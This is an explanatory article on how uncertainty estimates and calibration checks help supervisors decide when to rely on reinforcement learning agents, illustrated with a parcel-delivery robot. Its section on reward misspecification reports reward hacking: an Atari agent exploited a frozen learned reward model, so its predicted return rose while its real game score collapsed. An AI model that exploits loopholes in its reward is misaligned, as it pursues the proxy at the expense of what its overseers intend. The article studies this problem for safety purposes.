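# How uncertainty estimates help people understand and trust reinforcement learning agents

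## What an agent can be uncertain about, and what trust means

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action, the agent receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts it shifts toward actions that lead to higher scores. RL agents play video games and control robots.

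The basic method produces only actions, so someone watching the agent cannot tell whether it is in a familiar situation or a new one. Researchers have therefore built agents that also give a confidence report, which is any statement or display that shows a person how sure the agent is, such as "80% likely to succeed" or a coloured bar. In theory, people who see a confidence report should leave the agent alone when it is going to succeed and step in when it isn't. Whether they do depends on what the agent is sure or unsure of. So does how much a confidence report helps when the score used to train the agent is wrong and the agent has become very good at something nobody wanted.

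### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a depot. Its situation at any moment includes where it is, what its camera picks up and whether it is carrying a parcel. It chooses an action, such as stepping forward or turning, and then receives a reward, which the depot's engineers have set at +100 for a delivery, −100 for a crash and −1 for each step. The return is the total reward over one run, which starts at the loading bay and ends with a delivery or a crash.

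Two routes lead to the drop-off point. The long one takes 40 steps around the outside, where there is nothing to hit, so it always returns 100 − 40 = 60. The short one takes 10 steps through a yard full of forklifts. It returns 100 − 10 = 90 without a crash and −100 − 10 = −110 with one. To keep the arithmetic simple, a crash still counts as the full 10 steps. If 90% of crossings succeed, the short route returns 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−110) = 70 on average.

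The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The Q-value of an action is the return the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. This is the standard definition, used for instance in *Reward Machines* (2020). Many versions also give distant rewards less weight than near ones, but the robot's does not. At the loading bay, turning into the yard has a Q-value of 70 and turning toward the outer path has a Q-value of 60, so the robot should take the yard. The immediate reward doesn't help it choose, because the reward for the first step is −1 either way. For this reason, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises that an effective agent should choose actions by their long-run value, and many RL algorithms focus on estimating that value.

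If the chance of success is *p*, the yard is worth 200*p* − 110, which is more than the outer path's 60 only when *p* is above 0.85. A robot that estimates the chance at 90% when it is really 80% will keep choosing the yard, which is worth 50, over the outer path, which is worth 60.

### Five things to be unsure of

Some of the robot's uncertainty comes from chance. Even with perfect knowledge of the yard, it could not predict on which crossings a forklift will pull out as the robot passes. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of the arcade game Tetris, where the shape of each new piece is random however well the agent knows the game.

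The robot may also be unsure of the environment's dynamics, such as how often forklifts pull out or how far its wheels slide on wet concrete. More runs reduce this uncertainty but not the randomness of the forklifts. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) draws this distinction for RL in general.

A robot with an excellent model of the yard can still have a poor estimate of what its actions are worth. Many RL methods learn the Q-value of one situation partly from the agent's own estimate for the next, so an error near the drop-off point can spread back to the loading bay. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) therefore separates uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about values. In simple settings, a count of past visits gives a fair idea of how well the agent knows the dynamics in a given spot. That count is not enough to judge a value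 estimate, which also depends on how reliable the estimates it was learned from were and whether training covered that spot at all.

An agent can also be uncertain whether it will succeed, and a Q-value can hide the probability of success. Suppose that exactly 85% of yard crossings succeed. The yard and the outer path then both have a Q-value of 60, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. A human supervisor would still have a strong reason to prefer the outer path, because the robot crashes in 15 of every 100 yard crossings and never crashes on the outer path.

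Last, the robot may be unsure whether its rewards of +100, −100 and −1 express what the depot's operators want. Knowing the odds in the yard more precisely would not reduce this uncertainty.

Robotics researchers use a similar division. Israelsen (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, breaks a machine's "self-confidence" into outcome assessment, solver quality, model quality, alignment quality and past experience. An earlier account of the same framework, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), has a separate factor for how well the system turned the user's intentions into a task, for instance when software translates a spoken request into a reward function. The framework originated with systems that plan using a model of their task, and Israelsen shows how to compute two of the factors, outcome assessment and solver quality, but not alignment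 quality.

### Chance, ignorance and calibration

Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the task itself, and more experience does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more experience can reduce it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might put both at 50:50, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word.

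A single percentage doesn't show where uncertainty comes from. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who has no idea how it is weighted will both give 50% for heads. Similarly, the robot might report a 90% chance of crossing the yard after 9 successes in 10 attempts or after 9,000 in 10,000. If the true success rate were 75%, the short route would be worth only 40, yet the robot would still get nine or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. Getting 9,000 successes in 10,000 attempts would practically rule out a rate that low. The source of the uncertainty may not matter if the robot has to pick a route immediately, but it does matter if the robot can wait, refuse, or gather more information, all of which it can do by calling a supervisor.

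Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance also depends on the model. For a robot whose only input is its camera image, the forklifts' movements are random. If it also receives the shift timetable, much of that randomness becomes a pattern it hasn't learned yet. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more concepts than two words can cover. That seems right for RL agents, where at least five concepts are involved.

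Whether more data reduces an uncertainty is a bad test of whether it is epistemic. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. Someone flips a coin and hides the result. All the training data come from place A, where the observations are random and unrelated to the coin. The question concerns place B, where the observation is the hidden result. A million more samples from A leave the learner with one full bit of uncertainty, while a single observation at B removes all of it. Young therefore separates ignorance that more of the same data will remove from ignorance that only a different source of data will remove.

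Young writes about prediction, not rewards, but doubt about the intended reward also looks like the kind that more data of the same sort may not remove. On every run through the depot, the robot receives the reward that the engineers wrote down, which may differ from the one they had in mind. Even a million runs might not reveal a difference, but asking the depot manager one question might.

Any confidence figure the robot reports should also be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the runs to which it assigns 80% confidence succeed. Judging calibration takes many runs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the overconfidence of neural networks with two mistakes by an image classifier, which labelled one of the pictures "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty. Overconfidence is a real problem, but one such mistake doesn't prove that a classifier is overconfident, since a perfectly calibrated one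 would get about one in six of its 83% predictions wrong.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Suppose now that the robot's figures are good and a supervisor can see them. What ought to change?

Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on the agent, an attitude researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, such as whether the supervisor leaves the run to the robot or takes over the controls. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and insist on the distinction because recent evidence suggests that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system at the right moments.

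People's reliance on an agent does not always match their trust in it. A supervisor who distrusts the robot may still leave it alone because six other robots need her attention. Trust guides a person's intention to rely on an agent, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other influences on whether they do, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. So a display that raises trust by a point on a questionnaire may not change whether the person or the agent is in control.

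Appropriate reliance means relying on the agent when it would succeed and not when it would fail. A supervisor over-relies on a robot if she leaves it to a run it will fail, and under-relies if she takes over a run it would have finished. If she never intervenes with a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, she will have good results, but by the standard of Raees and Papangelis she isn't relying on it appropriately, because she also goes along with it in the 5% of runs that fail.

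These definitions come from studies in which a person accepts or rejects an AI system's advice. The advice is right or wrong, so an experimenter can mark each decision. A decision to rely on an agent is harder to mark when chance affects the outcome. If the supervisor lets the robot cross when its true chance of crossing safely is 95%, and a forklift hits it, she relied on it in a run that failed, but it is hard to call that a mistake. Experiments that score single outcomes will count some bad luck as bad judgement. A fairer test would compare the robot's chance of success with her own chance in its place, over many runs.

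### When the reward is wrong

All of this assumes that a successful run is a good one. That may not hold under reward misspecification, when the reward engineers train the agent on differs from what they want it to do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase.

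The reward in such a case is a proxy for the intended one. Amodei and colleagues stress that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Most of the uncertainties above, by contrast, would at least shrink with more or better experience.

The depot can have the same problem without anyone noticing. Suppose a forklift driver has to brake hard every time the robot crosses the yard, and the depot manager would have set a 30-point penalty for this if anyone had asked. Under the intended reward, the yard is worth 70 − 30 = 40, well below the outer path's 60. The robot still takes the yard because its reward omits the penalty, and its Q-value of 70 is correct for that reward. It reports a 90% chance of delivery, and 90% of its runs do end in a delivery. The confidence report is accurate, so a supervisor who relies on it will let the robot cross.

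Instead of writing the reward by hand, engineers can have a second model learn it from people's feedback. In the approach described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the user judges what the agent does, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the agent trains on the predicted rewards. But a learned reward is a proxy too. The paper reproduces an experiment on Atari video games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's return according to the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the model overrated, and the model received no new feedback that could have corrected it.

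A reward model can be uncertain about its own output, and Leike and colleagues described two uses for this uncertainty. During training, it can help identify the situations where a person's feedback would improve the model most. Later, when uncertainty is large, such as on inputs unlike anything in the training data, the agent can defer to a human or choose cautiously. At the depot, the robot might ask the manager about hard braking before it has made a thousand crossings. Both uses require the model to be uncertain about the inputs it is likely to get wrong, and Leike and colleagues judged that the deep learning methods of 2018 could not yet provide estimates good enough to handle unfamiliar inputs reliably.

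They also claimed only limited uses for such estimates. Their overview matches each proposed technique with the problems it might ease. It lists uncertainty estimates for reducing the amount of feedback people must give, handling situations that the feedback did not cover, and narrowing the gap between the reward and what the agent learns to do. It does not list them for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its reward, as the Atari agent did. The tools it lists for that problem include feedback that continues while the agent trains, hard limits on certain actions, and a deliberate search for the reward model's weak spots.

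## Estimating what a trained agent does not know

Leike and colleagues judged in 2018 that the available uncertainty estimates were not good enough for unfamiliar inputs. The main methods for RL agents date from about the same period and are still used, but work from 2025 and 2026 shows more clearly where they fail. They fail partly because researchers designed many of them for exploration, to steer an agent toward places where it still has something to learn. An estimate that is higher in unfamiliar places than in familiar ones can be enough for exploration, but a supervisor who reads "80% likely to succeed" needs that number to be accurate.

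A standard deep Q-network, or DQN, does not estimate its own uncertainty. It is a neural network that takes in a description of the situation, such as a camera image, and outputs one Q-value for each action. At the loading bay, the robot's network might output 70 for the yard and 60 for the outer path. It would also output two numbers for a photograph of a swimming pool, and they would look just as definite.

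### Several networks in place of one

The usual remedy is an ensemble, several networks trained to make the same prediction. The networks should give similar answers where the robot has plenty of experience, but each extrapolates differently where it has little, so the amount of disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to Q-networks. The agent has a shared body that processes the image and feeds ten small output networks, called heads. The heads start with different random weights, and each learns from its own earlier estimates. At the start of each game, the agent picks one head at random and follows it until the game ends. To estimate the agent's confidence instead, an engineer would run all ten heads and measure the spread of their Q-values.

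Because its heads share a body, Bootstrapped DQN ran only about 20% slower than an ordinary DQN, whereas ten complete networks would need about ten times the computation. Sharing a body also makes the heads disagree less. Across 49 Atari games, the agent reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN. That is good evidence of better exploration, but it doesn't establish that a spread of ten points between heads means an error of about ten points.

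In statistics, a bootstrap gives each copy of a model its own random sample of the data. Osband and colleagues tried this on Atari with copies they called heads. They found that it hardly mattered how much data the heads shared, a result they called strange, and settled on giving every head all the data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) offers a possible explanation, though it studied classifiers, not RL agents. Networks can disagree because of randomness in training, such as their starting weights, or because of which data they happened to learn from. An ensemble whose members all see the same data can reveal only the effect of randomness in training, but in Jain and Bates's experiments this was the larger part of the total. Their proofs also assume that the network can represent the true answer exactly, which nobody can verify for a robot that steers by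 camera.

Random starting weights do not always make the networks disagree where the agent lacks data. If every reward so far has been zero, all of them may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave each ensemble member a second network with random weights that training never changes, and summed the two networks' outputs to get the member's prediction. Where there are data, the trainable network learns to compensate for the fixed one, so the members agree. Elsewhere, the differences between the fixed networks should make the members disagree. This procedure gives the exact Bayesian answer for linear models with normally distributed noise, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

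*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the fixed networks often fail to keep an ensemble's predictions spread out where there are no data. When fitted to data that lay in separate clusters, both a plain ensemble of ten networks and an ensemble with the usual random priors lost their spread in the gaps between clusters. The usual random network is close to a straight line over the range tested, and the data on either side of a gap determine where a straight line runs between them.

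Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced it with a random function whose variability the engineer can set, and the uncertainty then grew with distance from the data. This works if distance reflects differences that matter to the task. Map coordinates would probably be fine for the robot, but camera images are harder because a passing cloud changes nearly every pixel, while a person half hidden behind a pallet, who matters far more, changes very few.

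### Learning the range of returns

An ensemble of ordinary Q-networks estimates average returns, and an average of 70 does not show that one crossing in ten ends in a crash. Distributional RL trains a network to predict the distribution of returns. One common version outputs quantiles, such as the return that only 5% of runs fall below. After enough crossings, the network should output −110 for the lowest tenth of the quantiles and 90 for the rest. This needs only one network with more outputs, so it adds little computation, and a supervisor can see from the lowest quantiles how bad a run could be.

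This range does not measure what the robot hasn't learned. Osband and colleagues (2018) show why, using a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. As the flips accumulate, a sensible belief about the coin's bias narrows around one half. The distributional estimate instead settles into two spikes, at heads and at tails, because every flip is one or the other, and more data never merges them. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, likewise conclude that the spread a distributional agent learns converges on the aleatoric uncertainty, and that such an agent does not by itself separate chance from ignorance.

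Before the network converges, the spread may not even be a good measure of chance. A robot with a 90% success rate will complete its first ten crossings without a crash about a third of the time. A network trained on those ten crossings could predict a return of 90 at every quantile. The spread would then be zero, which a supervisor might well take for certainty.

### Dividing the variance

Engineers can get both kinds of estimate by training an ensemble of distributional networks. Each network then predicts a mean return and a variance around it, and a standard result in probability splits the total:

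total variance = variance of the networks' means + mean of the networks' variances

The variance of the means is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, because it reflects how much the networks' predictions differ. The mean of the variances is the aleatoric part, because it reflects the randomness that each network predicts.

Suppose five networks at the loading bay predict mean returns of 62, 70, 48, 75 and 45 for the short route. Their average is 60. The differences from the average are 2, 10, −12, 15 and −15, and their squares add up to 698. Dividing by five gives a variance between networks of 139.6. If the networks' predicted variances average 400, the total variance is 539.6, about 26% of it epistemic.

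The average predicted return of 60 ties the yard with the outer path, but three of the five networks predict a higher return for the yard than for the outer path, and two predict a lower one. The yard's expected return is 200*p* − 110, where *p* is the chance of success, so the networks' predictions correspond to chances from 77.5% to 92.5%, with an average of 85%. Which route is better depends on where the true chance falls in that range, so it's worth collecting more data or asking someone.

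The formula splits up the uncertainty in the networks' predictions but does not test whether those predictions are accurate. In the actual yard, each run returns either 90 or −110, and at a success rate of 90% the variance from chance alone is 0.9 × 0.1 × 200² = 3,600. The networks' figure of 400 is a ninth of that. Using 3,600 instead would lower the epistemic share from 26% to under 4%, although the five networks would disagree exactly as much as before. The share can therefore mislead when reported alone, because a supervisor could easily read "4% epistemic" as "the robot has little left to learn here".

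Carrasco-Davis and colleagues split the variance another way. They measure how much the networks' predictions differ at each quantile, then average the result over the quantiles. Suppose one network predicts returns of 50 or 70 with equal probability, and another predicts 40 or 80. Both have a mean of 60, so the formula above attributes all 250 points of variance to chance. Splitting by quantile attributes 225 to chance and 25 to ignorance, because the networks predict different returns for a bad run. The total is the same, and both splits are reasonable, but they measure slightly different things.

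Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, find something similar across many published measures. In their account, the measure of uncertainty follows from the rule chosen for scoring predictions, so measures based on variance and on entropy can differ without either being wrong. Other researchers have proposed axioms to settle which measures are acceptable. In practice, a robot's supervisor can compare epistemic percentages from two systems only if both use the same definition.

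### How estimates pass errors to one another

The calculation so far assumes that each of the five networks learned from finished runs. If the networks instead learn from estimates for the next situation, errors in those estimates affect both the predicted values and their uncertainty.

Suppose the five networks estimate the value of the state one step after the loading bay at 63, 71, 49, 76 and 46, an average of 61, and the step into the yard loses 1 point. If each network learns from its own estimate, the values at the loading bay become 62, 70, 48, 75 and 45, and the disagreement remains. If all five learn from the shared average, their values at the loading bay all move toward 60, and the disagreement there disappears even though the networks have learned nothing about the yard.

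In 2018, Osband and colleagues proved a version of this for a system that always moves from one situation to another without reward. Even if the agent's uncertainty about the later situation is exactly right, a standard form of training gives the earlier situation zero uncertainty. They note that much of the work on Bayesian deep RL at the time trained its networks this way. Bootstrapped DQN avoids the problem because each head learns from its own targets.

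Choosing the action with the highest estimated value causes a different error. Suppose two actions are both worth 60, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. The larger estimate will be 70 three times out of four and 50 otherwise, which averages 65. An agent that learns from the larger estimate will therefore overvalue the situation by 5 points on average, and this error will also raise its estimates for earlier situations. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) describes the same effect in actor-critic methods, where one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The actor learns to favour actions that the critic slightly overestimates, and the critic's values drift upward.

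To counter the drift, many such agents lower their estimates where they are uncertain. Özalp's method subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation that the critic predicts. With a mean of 60, a variance of 400 and a multiple of 1, the agent would use 60 − 20 = 40. This number may be sensible for training, but if an engineer put it on screen as the expected return, the supervisor would see a figure that is deliberately too low.

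Randomised priors also cause a problem here. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show from the training rule that the trainable network in effect learns from the real reward plus the change in the fixed random network's output from one situation to the next. That change is unrelated to the task, so it acts as noise in the reward, and value learning spreads it further. To fix this, they use separate networks. One learns values from the reward alone, another learns to cancel the random prior wherever the agent has been, and a third carries the remaining uncertainty back to earlier situations.

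The test used a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. The new estimates distinguished unfamiliar situations from familiar ones better and followed the actual errors in value more closely. This is the kind of evidence needed to support a confidence report, although it comes from a single simple task. However, the variant that explored best passes back only the size of the remaining uncertainty, without its sign. The result is an optimistic score for how much novelty the agent could reach, which is useful for exploring but no longer describes a range of plausible returns.

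### When all the networks are wrong together

Suppose it rains for the first time. On wet concrete, the robot's chance of crossing safely drops to 70%, which makes the yard worth 30. The camera image looks much the same, and the five networks predict 69, 70, 70, 70 and 71. The variance between these predictions is 0.4, but each is about 40 points too high.

The networks agree because they have the same design and learned from the same dry crossings by the same procedure, so they tend to generalize in the same way. Using fifty networks would only measure that agreement more precisely. More dry crossings wouldn't help either because, as Young said, the missing information is in data of another kind.

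Alamri and colleagues divide the expected error into an epistemic part, an aleatoric part and bias, which is the distance between the ensemble's overall prediction and the truth. The first two can be computed directly from the networks, but computing the bias generally requires knowing the truth. On the rainy day, nearly all the avoidable error is bias, which cannot be calculated from the five outputs alone.

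Carrasco-Davis and colleagues recover some of it by adding a term for the distance between the ensemble's predictions and the target it is learning from. They used this measure to choose which past experiences an agent should study again, and it outperformed their comparison methods on a set of 57 Atari games. The target exists only after the agent has taken a step and observed the result, so the measure can help with retraining by showing that the robot was wrong about the wet yard, but the supervisor can't use it as a warning before the first wet crossing. The target also includes the agent's own estimate for the next situation, so it may contain the same error.

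### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Running several networks for every decision can be too slow for a small robot. Using dropout at run time requires only one network. Dropout switches off random units at each training update, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but if they leave it on and run the same image through the network 50 times, they get 50 slightly different Q-values and can use the spread to estimate the network's uncertainty. This requires no extra computation during training, but each decision takes 50 passes.

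Osband and colleagues prove in the paper on randomised priors that, with a fixed dropout rate, the spread after training is the same whether the data contain each experience once or a thousand times. The robot would report the same uncertainty after 9 successes in 10 attempts as after a thousand copies of that record. They concede that exact copies are a contrived case. Later versions of dropout adjust the rate to the data, which helps but doesn't guarantee how fast the spread shrinks. Özalp's 2026 agent uses dropout in both of its networks only to stabilise training, and Özalp states that the dropout does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. Dropout in a robot's network therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the robot can report what it hasn't learned.

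Evidential deep learning needs just one pass. Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, use a form of it in which the network outputs four numbers for each prediction: the expected mean, γ, and three others, ν, α and β. The uncertainties follow from a formula:

aleatoric = β / (α − 1)

epistemic = β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, which plays the role of the number of observations behind the prediction. With an aleatoric variance of 400, raising ν from 4 to 100 lowers the epistemic variance from 100 to 4. But the network predicts ν, like the other three numbers, rather than counting observations, and it may predict a high value for an image unlike any it has seen.

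Rajakrishnan and colleagues used the estimates to choose which experiences to store twice in the agent's memory. Their agents earned the highest rewards in four of five small arcade-style games, and an older uncertainty-based method did best in the fifth. The higher rewards show that the estimates were useful for training, but an estimate could be much too high or too low and still be useful for choosing experiences.

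### Randomness in the policy

Some agents have a policy that assigns a probability to each action, so the robot's software might show that it chose the yard with a probability of 73%. This number is how likely the policy was to choose the yard, which is not necessarily how likely the yard is to be the better route.

In many agents, that probability depends heavily on a setting. Özalp builds on a widely used method that adds an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably, to keep the agent trying different actions during training. In the simplest case, the best policy with this bonus picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*w*), where *w* is the weight of the bonus. If the robot values the yard at 70 and the outer path at 60, it chooses the yard 73% of the time with a weight of 10 and more than 99% of the time with a weight of 2, even though it has learned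 the same things about the depot in both cases.

Other agents pick a random action at a fixed rate, such as once every twenty steps, whatever they have learned. An agent can also lack knowledge without acting randomly. If its network assigns the yard a value of 70, the agent will steer into the yard on the wet concrete as consistently as on a dry day.

The policy's randomness also affects the other estimates. If the robot sometimes turns at random, its returns vary more, and Özalp notes that this variation enters the value targets as aleatoric uncertainty. Some of the "chance" in a confidence report may therefore come from the robot's own random choices. After training, engineers often remove this randomness by having the agent always take its most probable action, so the spread of returns learned with random actions may be too wide for the robot people work with.

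### Simulating the run beforehand

A Q-value summarizes all possible outcomes in one number. An agent with a model of the dynamics can simulate a run in advance and show where it might go wrong. To build such an agent, engineers train several networks to predict the next situation from the current situation and action. Each network outputs a probability distribution so that it can represent random events, such as a forklift pulling out.

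At the loading bay, the robot might simulate 200 crossings with each of five such models. Crashes within one model's 200 crossings reflect the chance represented in that model, while differences between the models' crash rates reflect what the robot does not know. If the rates are 9%, 10%, 10%, 11% and 10%, the robot can be fairly certain that the yard is risky. Rates of 0%, 2%, 5%, 18% and 25% have the same average, but they differ so much that the robot's estimate of the risk is very uncertain.

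*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the models that the data still allow. The paper measures it by variance or by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two models predict whether a forklift will pull out. If both give a 50% probability, the averaged prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of one bit. The difference is zero, so all the uncertainty comes from chance in the forklift's behavior. If one model gives 0% and the other 100%, the averaged prediction is again 50%, with an entropy of one bit, but each model's own entropy is zero. The difference is one bit, so all the uncertainty comes from ignorance, because the forklift is predictable but the robot hasn't learned its habits.

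Simulation takes a lot of computation, since a thousand crossings of 10 steps each require 10,000 predictions before the robot has moved. Errors also build up with each step. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets a 10-step crossing right about 90% of the time and the 40-step outer path only about 67%. The outer path could therefore look more uncertain just because it is longer, even though there is nothing on it to hit.

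The strongest guarantees are for much simpler environments. Ma and Lee prove that their agent explores nearly as efficiently as possible when the situations and actions form a finite list, so that it can keep exact beliefs about each. They also warn that small errors in the estimated reward can spread into the values, and their agent gives the estimated reward less weight where its uncertainty is high. Camera images can't be listed this way, and several neural networks that learned only from dry crossings can all simulate a dry yard on a wet day.

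### Predicting success directly

A supervisor mostly wants to know whether the parcel will arrive. An engineer can train a separate network on past episodes, each labeled as a success or failure, to estimate the probability that the current episode will succeed.

Valiente and Pilly (2024) argue more broadly for this kind of self-assessment in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*. They observe that autonomous agents often struggle in new environments, and hypothesise that these agents lack metacognition, the awareness and regulation of one's own cognitive processes. One of the two aspects of metacognition they focus on is competence awareness, which a success predictor gives an agent in a simple form.

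The agent's value estimates are a poor substitute because they predict expected return, not the chance of success. They rank the yard above the outer path when the yard has a 90% success rate, although the outer path never fails.

A success predictor has little relevant data for tasks unlike those in its training data, which are also the tasks where a supervisor would most want its help. Having the agent attempt the new task a few times would provide relevant examples. These attempts carry little risk in a computer game, but in a yard full of forklifts, one might end in a crash.

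Engineers can score such a predictor by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. A high AUROC doesn't show that the percentages are accurate. A predictor that gave 99% to every success and 98% to every failure would score a perfect 1, so calibration needs a separate test. A single percentage also doesn't separate chance from ignorance. Training several predictors and comparing their outputs would partly separate the two, but this method has the weaknesses of any ensemble.

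### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model chooses its actions by writing text, such as a plan or a software command. It may have no Q-values to inspect, but engineers can still ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, or run it several times and compare the results.

Asking the agent takes the least computation, because it requires no training and only one more reply. If the robot ran on a language model, the supervisor could ask how likely it was to cross the yard safely, and it might answer "90%". But the model produces that number in the same way as the rest of its text. Unless someone has given it a record of past crossings or trained it to match its stated figures to results, the number may not be based on any crossings. A fluent explanation of the figure comes from the same process, so it adds little independent support.

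To measure agreement between repeated samples, the engineer gives the model the same request ten times and counts how often it chooses the same action. If eight of ten plans go through the yard, the agreement is 80%. This takes about ten times as much computation as a single plan. Someone also has to decide which plans count as the same, since plans can follow the same route in completely different words, or differ in one important turn despite being worded almost identically.

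The 80% measures how consistently the model chooses the yard, which may be quite different from the chance of getting across safely. If the yard closed this morning and nobody updated the map, all ten plans may still go through it. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, so the problem with random policies applies here too. Because all ten samples come from one network, they share mistakes even more than the members of an ensemble do. Unlike a predictor trained on actual successes and failures, agreement between samples isn't based on outcomes.

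### Matching the method to the question

The methods measure different things, so an estimate that helps answer one question can be useless for another. The table lists questions that someone responsible for the robot might ask.

| Question | Method | What to read off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the robot had enough experience to value this route? | Ensemble of Q-networks, preferably with randomised priors | Spread between the networks' Q-values | The networks can agree and all be wrong |
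| How bad could a bad run be? | Distributional RL | The lowest predicted returns | Rare crashes may be missing from the data |
| Would more practice on this route help? | Ensemble of distributional networks | Variance between networks, next to the variance within them | The split depends on the definition and on the networks' own predictions |
| Where on the route might something go wrong? | Ensemble of dynamics models | Crashes in simulated runs, model by model | Slow, and errors grow with the length of the run |
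| Will this run end in a delivery? | Success predictor | Predicted probability of success | Little to go on in new tasks |
| Can a small robot get a rough estimate cheaply? | Dropout at run time, or evidential deep learning | Spread over repeated passes, or the epistemic term of the formula | Dropout can ignore the amount of data; evidential networks predict their own evidence |
| Would a language-model agent make the same choice again? | Repeated samples | Share of samples that choose the same action | Agreement is not a chance of success |
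| Does the reward express what the depot manager wants? | None of the above; this needs uncertainty about the reward itself, for instance from an ensemble of reward models | Disagreement about the reward | The reward models can share a mistake too |

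## Checking whether the estimates are calibrated

Suppose the depot's engineers have trained a success predictor, and the robot now reports a percentage before each run. Training doesn't guarantee that 90% of the runs marked "90%" will end in a delivery. To check, the engineers have to define what the percentage predicts, collect runs not used in training, group them by reported percentage, and compare that percentage with the share of runs in each group that succeeded. If the percentages are off, the engineers can correct them, but then they need new runs to test the correction.

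### Settling what the number predicts

Calibration checks are easy to get wrong. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) tested controllers that learn how to set up a language model for each task, such as which prompt template to use and how much retrieved text to include. There were 729 possible setups, and Paul defined confidence as the probability that a controller's scores gave to the setup it chose. Across four training runs of 60 tasks each, this confidence averaged 0.0014, while about 60% of the tasks succeeded. The calibration error was 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1.

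That number is the probability of choosing a particular setup, not a forecast of success, so its low value doesn't show extreme underconfidence. With 729 setups and little experience to tell them apart, each gets a probability of about 1/729, or 0.0014, however easy the task is. Likewise, the robot's 73% probability of choosing the yard is not its chance of crossing safely. Paul suggests two fixes, rescaling the probabilities on held-out tasks or using the difference in estimated value between the two best setups, but tested neither.

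In the robot example, the event is that a run through the yard ends in a delivery, and the robot reports its confidence at the loading bay. Forecasts of delivery within five minutes, or forecasts made halfway across the yard, would need separate tests.

The engineers should also send the robot through the yard on every test run, whatever its confidence. Otherwise it would cross only when its estimate was above 85%, and nobody would learn how its 50% forecasts turn out. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments on agents built on large language models (LLMs), gives similar advice. If an agent's confidence decides when it stops or when someone steps in, evaluators should switch that mechanism off during testing or correct for its effect on the data. At the depot, this probably means testing with dummy forklifts, since some runs will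 end in crashes.

### One hundred test runs

Suppose the engineers collect 100 runs and the robot states one of three confidence levels before each.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Deliveries | Observed success | Gap | Share of runs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 points | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 |

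A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed success on the vertical axis. If the estimates are perfectly calibrated, every point is on the diagonal. The robot's 70% group is on the diagonal, and the other two are below it, which means the robot is overconfident in those two groups.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed success, weighted by the number of runs in each group. Here it is 0.05 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.09. If a system gives finer percentages, such as 83% or 86%, engineers first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The choice of bins affects the result, and Lin and colleagues warn that it can change which of two systems looks better calibrated.

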